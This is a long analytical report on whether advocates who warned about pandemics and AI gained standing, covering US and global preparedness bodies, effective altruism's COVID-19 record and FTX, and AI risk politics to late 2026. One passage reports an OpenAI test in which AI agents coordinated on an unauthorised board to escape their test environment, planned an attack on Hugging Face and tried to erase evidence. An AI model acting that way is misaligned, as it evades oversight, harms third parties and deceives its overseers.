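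One American agency has lasted through several changes of government. In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina and a bird flu scare, Congress passed a law creating an assistant secretary for preparedness in the health department. The assistant secretary's agency, now called the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), manages the national stockpile of medical supplies and buys vaccines for emergencies. Congress renewed the law in 2013 and 2019, each time revising it in response to recent emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024). Many of its provisions were due to expire in 2023, but funding has continued.

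ASPR's budget for 2026 was about $3.7 billion (ASPR 2026). Trump asked for $355 million less for 2027, a cut of about a tenth, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*. The White House office and ASPR both have a basis in law, but ASPR also has a large budget and people outside government who would miss it. For example, it spends $240 million a year helping hospitals prepare, and nearly every member of Congress represents an area with a hospital.

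The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) has lasted for almost ten years. Norway, India, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the World Economic Forum launched it in January 2017, after Ebola showed that companies would not finish vaccines for diseases with few paying customers. In January 2020, when China had reported only a few hundred cases of the new coronavirus, CEPI was funding work on vaccines against it, including Moderna's. Many donors promise money for several years at a time, and no single donor can close CEPI by leaving. But donors have still neglected it, pledging about $1.5 billion at its main fundraising summit in 2022, when it sought $3.5 billion for its next five years.

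The WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than three years after they began negotiating. In committee, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against and 11 abstained. It commits governments to do more to prevent outbreaks and to share vaccines and treatments more fairly. Its hardest part is an exchange in which countries quickly share samples of dangerous viruses, and drug companies that use them set aside a fifth of their production for the WHO to distribute during a pandemic. The members left the details to an annex they aimed to finish by May 2026. Countries can sign only after members adopt the annex, and 60 must ratify the agreement before it binds anyone. It was not in force in late 2026, so it is evidence that governments remained interested, but not yet that anything has changed.

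A less famous reform has gone further. In 2024 the WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks, and created a new level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". The United States objected, but the amendments came into force in September 2025 for every member that had not. A rule that applies unless a government objects is easier to sustain than one that 60 parliaments must approve.

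Preparedness bodies seem to last longer when they have multi-year funding and many members than when they have only a law behind them. The pandemic office was backed by a law, but one president could still empty it of staff. The WHO continues to operate despite losing its largest donor and having to cut more than a fifth of its jobs. These few cases can't prove the pattern, and bodies with many members take years to reach agreement.

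### What happened to the people who ran the offices

Klain, who had called for a permanent official in charge of epidemics, gained the most influence. He became Biden's first chief of staff in 2021. But he had worked for Biden long before Ebola, so the appointment is weak evidence that being right helped his career.

Cameron did well when her party was in power. After leaving the White House in 2017, she joined the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank, and publicly criticised the 2018 merger. Biden then let her rebuild the unit she had founded. She now teaches at Brown University, according to Just Security's *Beth Cameron*, and contributed to Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats. Its lead author, Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, was Biden's homeland security adviser. Raj Panjabi, who succeeded Cameron at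 the NSC, has also kept warning publicly, as in Panjabi (2026), *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*.

The people who worked for Trump moved on without much damage to their careers. Ziemer took a senior post at USAID after the merger. Borio left the White House in 2019, and after the 2020 election she joined the board that advised Biden on COVID-19.

None of these pandemic experts suffered as Paul Moore did at HBOS, perhaps because universities, foundations and think tanks can use expertise in epidemics whoever is president. But their power in government has depended on who wins elections. By August 2026 the office that Friedrichs had built up had one official. Friedrichs told the Washington Post that month that Trump's cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less well prepared.

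## Did effective altruists gain standing from COVID-19?

Effective altruists had private money, so they depended less on who was president than the White House's pandemic experts did. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, including reducing catastrophic risks. Many of the people and donors behind its pandemic work also work on the dangers of AI, so its experience is the closest precedent for AI risk advocates. COVID-19 brought in a rush of money and some access to politicians, but the movement lost an expensive election and did not get the federal spending it wanted. Its clearest gains since then have concerned engineered organisms, which COVID-19 did little to prove dangerous.

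### What the movement had said and funded

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) describes a three-year, $16 million grant to the centre, which it considered the leading American think tank on pandemic policy. In September 2019, about three months before the first reports from Wuhan, it recommended another $20.2 million. It also paid for Event 201, the centre's coronavirus exercise, but attracted far less suspicion over the exercise than Bill Gates did.

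The movement's best-known warning came from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* appeared in Britain on 5 March 2020, six days before the World Health Organization first called COVID-19 a pandemic. In it, Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) within a century. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he discussed his estimates of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in 30 for engineered ones.

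The low figure for natural pandemics rests on humans having survived for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 percent chance of wiping them out in each century, the chance of surviving this long would be about 1 in 500 million. At 1 in 10,000 per century, it would be 82 percent. Engineered diseases have no such record. Ord also pointed out that a natural virus evolves to spread, while someone designing a weapon may be trying to kill as many people as possible. But 1 in 30 was his own judgement, and the blog post *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* argues that he did not give enough support for either number.

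COVID-19 confirmed only part of what the movement had said. It killed about 0.3 percent of the world's population, and the movement was mostly concerned about far worse diseases. Almost four years after *The Precipice* came out, Ord said in his talk *The Precipice Revisited* that COVID-19 had not been an existential risk but had "acted as a warning shot", because it made a worse catastrophe easier to imagine.

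If the virus escaped from a laboratory, more of the movement's warnings were correct. Ord thinks credible investigations are about evenly split on whether it did. But he had told Wiblin and colleagues that he attributed little of the risk of extinction to scientists who make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and that he worried more about weapons.

### Whether they were early in February 2020

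Some effective altruists and rationalists say they recognised the danger of COVID-19 before almost everyone else. Rationalists study how to reason better, many of them on the online forum LessWrong, and the two groups overlap. People use the claim as a reason to trust both groups on other subjects, including AI.

The table compares some of their early posts with what was happening elsewhere. The dates come from *Has LessWrong been a good early alarm bell for the pandemic?*, which a LessWrong member wrote during the first wave, and from a much later critique, Yarrow's *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?*

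| Date in 2020 | Effective altruists and rationalists | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | Matthew Barnett warns of a possible global disaster on the Effective Altruism Forum | 37% of Americans in a poll are very concerned about the virus spreading in the US |
| 2–3 February | The careers organisation 80,000 Hours releases a podcast on the outbreak | The *New York Times* reports that many experts expect a pandemic |
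| 20 February | LessWrong has had only six posts on the virus | The WHO declared an emergency three weeks earlier |
| 25 February | LessWrong members discuss when to cancel a workshop | The CDC warns that disruption to daily life may be severe |
| 28 February | LessWrong's most prominent early post tells readers to prepare | Share prices have been falling for several days |

Barnett's post is the best evidence for the claim. He estimated a more than 2 percent chance that the virus would kill over 50 million people within a year. That did not happen, but he noticed that people might spread the virus before they felt ill, which many experts missed when they compared the virus with SARS.

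Others in the movement were much less worried. On 30 January one reader of Barnett's post bet a friend $100, at even odds, that confirmed deaths in 2020 would not exceed 10,000. Within about a week the reader thought he would probably lose. On Metaculus, a forecasting site popular with the movement, the median forecast for deaths rose from about 3,500 to just over 10,000 in the same period. Governments reported about 1.8 million deaths in 2020.

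Yarrow calls the story that LessWrong was early on COVID-19 "a complete myth". The LessWrong member who counted the posts was milder, but also found that the forum had lagged behind the stock market by about a week. Readers replied that the number of posts was a poor measure, because some of them had been preparing privately since early February and assumed others would work it out too. Someone who worked in an Australian emergency department said LessWrong had consistently been two or three days ahead of the hospital's managers. Another reply was that few people beat the stock market, so being a week behind it was not much of a failure.

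Dominic Cummings, then the chief adviser to Britain's prime minister, credited rationalist writers with convincing him that the government had to change its policy. Yarrow doubts this, because Britain did not lock down until late March, and by then more than 200 scientists had publicly called for tougher measures. If Cummings's account is right, these writers influenced the government because someone powerful read them, although they were not the first to see the danger.

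In an April 2020 podcast interview that Yarrow quotes, Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher and effective altruist with a medical background, said that many effective altruists had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" compared with most other people. But he thought the British government's scientific advisers had been weeks ahead of the movement's discussions, and that effective altruists had made confident claims they could have checked in a textbook. Lewis himself was wrong to worry that cloth masks might spread the virus, which he did partly because he mistakenly thought people caught it mostly by touch.

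Some effective altruists have criticised their own response. David Manheim had pushed for years for better pandemic forecasting, but admits in *A Personal (Interim) COVID-19 Postmortem* that he did not start forecasting specific pandemic questions on most platforms until at least mid-March. *How we failed*, a review by people who had tried to help with the response, describes some members' reactions in February 2020 as exemplary but says the community then overreacted through 2021. It also praises a campaign from outside the movement, in which the Czech writer Petr Ludwig helped get his whole country wearing home-made masks within about a week.

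The specialists the movement had funded deserve more credit than its bloggers. Richard Bruns of the Johns Hopkins centre wrote on 12 February, in a comment on *EA should wargame Coronavirus* (2020), that the centre's staff had been working on the virus "basically full-time" for a month. Amesh Adalja, who recognised the danger in January, worked there. Open Philanthropy had chosen a good group to fund, and that skill is more useful to a donor than noticing an outbreak a week before the newspapers.

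### Guarding Against Pandemics and the Flynn campaign

Most of the new money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had made a fortune from FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange. His brother Gabe founded a lobbying group, Guarding Against Pandemics, in July 2020. *Before FTX collapse, founder poured millions into pandemic prevention* (Diamond, 2022) found that the brothers and their network had spent at least $70 million on the cause since October 2021. The lobbying group hired at least 26 lobbyists, and the brothers met the leaders of both parties in Congress.

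This access produced little. Congress did not pass the large preparedness fund that the group wanted, and the House's smaller version had already died in the Senate. A well-known pandemic expert told Diamond that the brothers seemed sincere but had no clear goals. Others wondered whether Sam Bankman-Fried was using pandemic preparedness to win allies who could help him with cryptocurrency rules.

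Bankman-Fried also tried to put an ally in Congress. Carrick Flynn, who had worked on pandemic preparedness and helped to found a research centre on AI governance at Oxford, ran in the 2022 Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. Bankman-Fried had never met Flynn, according to a report in Puck quoted by Election Law Blog. Still, Protect Our Future, a political action committee that Bankman-Fried largely funded, spent $11.4 million on the race, according to ProPublica's *Oregon's 6th District House Race*. About $10.5 million of that supported Flynn, according to ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*, and the rest paid for attacks on his opposition.

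Flynn came second with 18.4 percent of the vote, half of Andrea Salinas's share, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon's 6th Congressional District election, 2022 (May 17 Democratic primary)*. The committee spent about $870 for each of his 13,052 votes.

The money itself seems to have hurt Flynn. When a group close to the House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, also backed him, six of his rivals issued a joint statement condemning it (OPB, 2022). Robin Logsdon, who managed one rival's campaign, told Willamette Week (*A Crypto Billionaire's Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon*, 2022) that so much spending could only turn the election into "a referendum on Carrick". Salinas was also lucky, because she was advertising on abortion rights when the Supreme Court's draft decision to end them leaked. Flynn's defeat is therefore weak evidence of whether voters cared about pandemics, since most of them knew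 him only from television advertisements.

Bankman-Fried's money also went to some candidates who won. Robert Garcia and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, who had said they would make pandemic preparedness a priority, both entered Congress from California. But few people from the movement gained government posts through COVID-19. Jason Matheny, who had close ties to effective altruism, took a senior White House technology job in 2021, but he had already run a research agency for the intelligence services.

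### The collapse of FTX

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. His foundation, the FTX Future Fund, had promised more than $25 million for biosecurity. Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) reported that the fund's leaders had resigned and warned that they probably could not pay many of their grants. Gabe Bankman-Fried left Guarding Against Pandemics, and its interim head said its future was uncertain. The news organisation ProPublica (2022) returned $1.6 million it had received to report on pandemics.

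After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, the movement's main donor, said it might help groups that had lost money, according to Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development?* But it did not respond to COVID-19 by giving more to the movement's main pandemic think tank, the Johns Hopkins centre. In 2023 it gave the centre $10 million over three years, about half as much as in 2019. The earlier grant also paid for a training programme, so the real cut may have been smaller.

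FTX gets too much of the blame for another failure, that of a proposed California tax to fund pandemic prevention. In late 2021, campaigners proposed raising the state's income tax on earnings above $5 million by 0.75 percentage points for ten years. State analysts expected this to raise between $500 million and $1.5 billion a year, half of which would have gone to a new institute for detecting and preventing pandemics. Guarding Against Pandemics gave the campaign $12 million, and Open Philanthropy's political arm gave $10 million.

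The campaign was in trouble before FTX failed. The Los Angeles Times' *California's public health tax is dead for the year* (2022) reported that the campaign's backers deliberately submitted their signatures a day late in July 2022, which moved the vote from 2022 to 2024. Voters had become more worried about inflation. By November 2023 the campaign had $78.56 and had not received a cash donation for 15 months, according to the newspaper's *What's the fate of California's pandemic preparedness ballot measure* (2023). Cash donations had therefore stopped about three months before FTX failed. Open Philanthropy, which still had plenty of money, also decided not to support the campaign in 2023 and 2024.

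The fraud conviction then made it harder to win support for the tax. Matt Lesenyie, a political scientist, said an opponent could ask why a convicted criminal should decide California's policy. In June 2024 the campaigners withdrew the measure. In return, the governor agreed to let an existing research programme cover pandemic prevention, but with no new money (Los Angeles Times, *Deals would pull pandemic preparedness, children's health measures from November ballot*, 2024).

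### Three quieter campaigns

Groups with smaller budgets and narrower aims did better. 1Day Sooner, which Open Philanthropy has supported, began in 2020 as a campaign for human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In an ordinary trial, researchers have to wait for volunteers to catch the disease on their own, and if 1 percent do during the trial, 15,000 unvaccinated volunteers produce only 150 cases. A challenge trial can give an answer in weeks with perhaps 100 people.

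Tens of thousands of people told 1Day Sooner that they would take part in challenge trials. Britain ran the world's first COVID-19 challenge trial in 2021, deliberately giving the virus to 36 young volunteers. About half became infected and none fell seriously ill. But vaccines were already in use by then, so the trial did not speed them up. 1Day Sooner continued after the emergency and moved on to other diseases, such as hepatitis C and malaria.

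The movement's donors have also paid for work on screening DNA orders. Laboratories can buy made-to-order DNA, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus. Suppliers that screen compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Many large companies have done this voluntarily since 2009. In 2024 the American government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. The immediate reason for this policy was President Biden's 2023 order on AI, not COVID-19, and its replacement stalled under President Trump. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025.

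The warning about mirror life has spread furthest among scientists. Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it either, so it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

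In December 2024, 38 scientists described this danger in the journal *Science* and in a technical report of about 300 pages. They included Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins centre, two Nobel laureates, and Kate Adamala, a biologist who had stopped working towards mirror cells. They thought that nobody could make a mirror bacterium for at least ten years, and asked scientists not to try and funders not to pay for it. Open Philanthropy helped to fund the discussions that followed. Scientists held conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium. Some chemists worry that restrictions will also hold back harmless work on mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs. In 2026 the restraint was still mainly voluntary for both scientists and funders.

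No disaster has proved these scientists right. They persuaded their colleagues with technical arguments, and some of them proposed restrictions that could end their own careers. Like the economists at the Bank for International Settlements, they were insiders in the field they wanted to change. That probably helped them more than any credit effective altruism had earned from COVID-19.

### Why the gains were so uneven

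The movement made more progress against engineered pandemics than on general preparedness. DNA screening and the mirror life warning advanced, while the California tax and the federal fund, which would have helped against any pandemic, both failed. This is evidence against one explanation for the mixed result, which is that the movement was only partly right. On that account, governments had little reason to listen to people who worried mostly about weapons, because COVID-19 was probably not designed as one. If that were the main reason, the movement should have done best on natural outbreaks and worst on engineered ones.

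The movement's reliance on Bankman-Fried explains more. His bankruptcy ended grants, removed the head of the movement's lobbying group and embarrassed politicians who had taken his money. But the bankruptcy cannot explain Flynn's defeat or the Senate's refusal to pass the preparedness fund, which both came months earlier.

The general loss of interest in pandemics fits those dates better. Many people in biosecurity expected the usual cycle of panic and neglect, but Ord said "we didn't even see a panic stage". According to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, American spending on biodefence rose from about $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026. After inflation, the increase was only a little over a fifth. Campaigns that needed voters or large budgets suffered most from this loss, whereas persuading a few hundred biologists not to build something costs much less.

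Researchers could separate the three explanations by comparing the incomes of groups working on pandemics from 2019 to 2026. Suppose groups that had taken FTX money lost 50 percent of their income between 2022 and 2024, while similar groups in the movement that had not lost 20 percent. FTX's collapse would then account for about 30 percentage points of the loss. If pandemic groups outside the movement also lost 20 percent, the general loss of interest would probably explain the rest. To test whether being only partly right mattered, researchers could compare projects with the same donors and see whether those on natural diseases grew faster after 2020 than those on engineered ones.

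The comparison could overstate the scandal's effect, because FTX mostly funded new groups, which often fail anyway. It could also understate the effect, because the scandal may have scared donors away from groups that never took FTX's money.

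## What have AI risk advocates gained from being right so far?

Some effective altruists had been warning about AI for years before COVID-19. They and other AI risk advocates claimed that AI would advance fast, that AI models would behave in unsafe ways, and that AI could cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. By late 2026 the first two claims had proved correct, but no catastrophe had happened. Being partly right has brought the advocates a great deal of attention and made some of those who founded AI companies very rich, but it has led to few binding laws.

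### Which claims have come true

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the code at leading AI companies. Some advocates even underestimated the pace. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected that companies would invest $520 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, but the actual figure will likely be between $650 billion and $700 billion.

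A year earlier, some people thought the advocates had been proved wrong. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found a smaller advance than they had expected. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the "doomer narratives" were wrong, because no company had built a system that improved itself and left its competitors behind. Several companies were indeed still close together, but AI kept improving quickly, so this was poor evidence that progress had stalled.

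The best-known example of unsafe behaviour came from OpenAI's own tests. Between May and July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) worked together to get out of their testing environment. *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026) describes how the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, planned an attack on the company Hugging Face (which hosts AI models and data) and tried to erase the evidence. Carson campaigns for AI regulation, but he draws on a report by OpenAI and another by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had an incentive to play the incident down, so its account is strong evidence.

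An incident like this supports the claim about catastrophe only a little, because people who expect AI to turn out well also expect some accidents. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is heading for catastrophe. If the incident was 95 percent likely in that case and 50 percent likely if companies will fix such problems in time, the estimate should rise to about 17 percent.

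Some critics think no evidence could count against the advocates. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument to answer. If the danger comes only from far stronger systems, good behaviour by today's models cannot disprove it. One reader replied that it is unreasonable to accept only experimental evidence about something nobody has built yet. Matthew Barnett wrote one of the earliest warnings about COVID-19 on the Effective Altruism Forum, so he does not dismiss every alarm. But the three critics founded Mechanize to automate work, so they have an interest in the answer.

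### Dylan Matthews's change of mind

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruism conference and was surprised to find most people talking about AI. He wrote in Vox that he feared speculation about a technology that did not exist would distract the movement from helping poor people and animals. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he called it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong.

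Matthews had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He also distrusted any argument that required a lot of imagination. He now thinks large institutions are worse at prediction than he believed, or have less reason to try. The people he met in 2015 included Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic, Amanda Askell, who shapes Claude's personality, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded Redwood Research. They all risked their careers on AI, and Matthews says this worked out better than he could have imagined.

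He now trusts this community "much, much more". He points out that two of its members, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025, though they underestimated how much money AI companies would earn. He still doubts some of the advocates' beliefs, such as that the economy will grow by 30 percent a year, but he no longer dismisses that idea outright.

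Matthews works for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which funds much of the work on AI risk. He discloses this, and his 2015 article shows that he was once willing to annoy the same people. A bigger problem is that his evidence concerns how fast AI would advance and how much it would matter, and a group can predict those things well without judging the danger well. He also chose his examples after learning who had succeeded, though he mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as a case where this kind of speculation went badly wrong.

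Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's highest prize for their work on neural networks, had changed their minds earlier. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, saying he had once thought general AI was decades away. Bengio began campaigning the same year. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with them, remains unworried.

### Attention after Jacob Coxon's resignation

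On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Forlini (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views two days later. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views.

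More eminent people than Coxon have given this warning, and Lichtenberg (2026) doubts that his argument was new in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. One difference was that current employees publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Coxon also left by choice and gave up his shares, whereas HBOS and Citigroup pushed their critics out.

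Another explanation is that the public had already turned against the AI industry, mainly over the data centres that run its models. Lichtenberg also mentions what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it. Because a cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, the size of Coxon's audience does not make him more credible than Hinton or Leike.

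Politicians responded at once. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". But *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that a senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, said people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Forlini complained that Coxon had not answered the most important question, what to do. Coxon did have suggestions, such as agreements between the leading American companies to slow down together, but nothing as complete as Warren's plan for a consumer agency. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that New York's city council, which was considering its own package of AI bills, invited him to testify on 5 October.

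### Jobs inside AI companies

Advocates have gained far more jobs in AI companies than in government. Amodei is the clearest example, and Olah, Askell and Hubinger also hold influential positions at Anthropic. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development.

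People in these jobs do not always have control. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) recounts that in 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise money and win. Amodei later left to start a competitor, Anthropic. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan suggests that even a company led by people who worry about AI may not be able to solve the problem while competing.

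### What was proposed and what was adopted

Coxon's resignation led to many proposals. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that it united three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. The table shows some of the main proposals and how far each had progressed.

| Proposal | Supporters | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| A "kill switch" that lets people shut down any AI system | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Bill in the House |
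| A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Legislation announced |
| A special committee of Congress on AI | Ruben Gallego | Democratic leaders undecided in September |
| Continuous access for outside evaluators | Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman | Voluntary promise by both companies |

The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders gave no sign of hurrying. Many Democrats said they would act in 2027 if they won a majority. Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) was still setting out principles for a federal law, including independent audits and a speed limit on AI systems that build better AI systems.

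Governments had adopted some measures before Coxon resigned. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies with the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A 2025 California law makes large AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The Biden administration created a small federal agency in 2023 that tests models companies submit voluntarily. The White House has also begun to decide who may use certain dangerous models. Hashim argues in *Government control of AI has begun* that it does so without clear rules.

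Amodei concedes that advocates had mostly asked for modest measures, such as transparency laws and chip export limits, because nothing stronger seemed possible. They have been fairly successful in getting those measures. But many of their other gains depend on promises that a company can withdraw. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and Mistral said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index's method penalised companies that let customers modify their models.

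### Public opinion and money

Americans have turned against the AI industry, but polls on data centres show more worry about electricity bills than about extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent of respondents said building data centres quickly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity prices. Other pollsters found that at least 71 percent opposed having a data centre nearby. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had both welcomed the industry, but in 2026 they moved to restrict or pause construction.

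The advocates did little to cause this anger, but it has given them a more receptive audience. The alliance may be fragile. Someone who opposes data centres because of electricity prices might stop objecting if the companies paid for their own power plants, even though that would not make AI safer.

Most of the money has gone to advocates who built AI. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such sale ever, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, so some of it may eventually pay for work on AI risk. People who left to give warnings did much worse financially. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million when he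 left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Critics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction because it helps them. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts them with tobacco companies, which delayed regulation by asking for more research on the harm cigarettes were already doing. He thinks AI executives emphasise future disasters to distract politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and other present problems. As evidence, he notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 but did not observe it themselves. He thinks they probably just noticed that the story worked, and does not claim that they planned this together.

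Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar point after Coxon resigned, telling the Associated Press that the public was once again discussing extinction while armies were already using AI systems to kill people. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks Anthropic used its reputation for safety as marketing and neglected the harm its chatbot could already do.

Alexander, a blogger with many readers among effective altruists, calls the theory of a corporate plot "clearly false". He points out that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. He also shows that company leaders were worried before they had companies. Amodei, for example, joined a long discussion of how to reduce the risk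 from superintelligence in October 2013, before he worked in technology.

This is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, because he cannot have formed the belief to help a company that did not exist. But a sincere warning can still benefit the person who gives it. Central bankers, for example, gained new powers from the largely correct theory that finance is unstable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to letting an industry regulate itself. Alexander's evidence does not answer that objection. When Karpf wrote the paper in September, Anthropic was telling investors that it could compete for $30 trillion of revenue.

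The two sides also partly agree about what to do. Independent audits and mandatory incident reporting would help whether the danger is a chatbot that assists fraudsters or a system that escapes human control. The sides disagree more about whether to put political effort into slowing the most advanced research.

### The dispute over who speaks for the warning

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Amodei, Altman, Hinton and Bengio all signed it. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the same organisation published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of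 using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how varied the signatories are. They include three winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, admitted that the signatories "disagree on almost everything". Some, like the psychologist Steven Pinker, have long been sceptical that AI will wipe people out, and a few run technology companies. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many people accept the advocates' main argument.

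The more significant signatures came from people who have worried about AI for as long as Amodei has. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), signed, as did the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. Amodei's 2013 discussion was about MIRI's strategy. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) says he is not sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you think you can do it more safely than others. But he argues that anyone who tries has a duty to do everything possible to end the race, and that Anthropic has not done so.

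Anthropic holds that staying out would leave AI to less careful companies or to authoritarian governments. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress. Mowshowitz (2026), another long-standing outside advocate, goes through Amodei's later proposals one by one in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but is frustrated that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Politicians who want to act on the warning can now choose between advocates who want rules for the race and advocates who want to stop it. Governments had a similar choice when economists split over austerity, and they followed the economists they preferred.

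### Who has gained most

Early outsiders such as Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, have gained attention and spread their ideas. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was a bestseller, and the ban Sanders wants is close to what they have asked for. But no government has stopped the development of superintelligence, and neither man holds public office. One can also doubt how much of the change they caused, since films had made dangerous machines familiar decades earlier and people might have become frightened anyway once AI improved.

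Newspapers and governments listened more readily to famous scientists who began warning about AI later, such as Hinton and Bengio, because of what they had already achieved. Bengio now chairs an international report on AI safety that governments commissioned. Hinton won a Nobel prize in 2024 for his early work on neural networks, not for his warnings about AI. Robert Shiller's prize was also for older research rather than his warning about house prices.

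Leaders of AI companies have gained the most by far. Amodei has a fortune, a large audience, and more power over how AI develops than almost any official. He and Altman also helped shape the debate that followed Coxon's resignation. They succeeded more because they predicted that AI would advance quickly than because they warned that it could be dangerous. Burry likewise grew rich by betting that mortgages would fail, not by warning people. Anthropic's reputation for caution may have helped it recruit staff and raise money, but someone who foresaw the same progress and thought AI was safe could also have made a fortune.

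## How far are the two crises a guide to AI?

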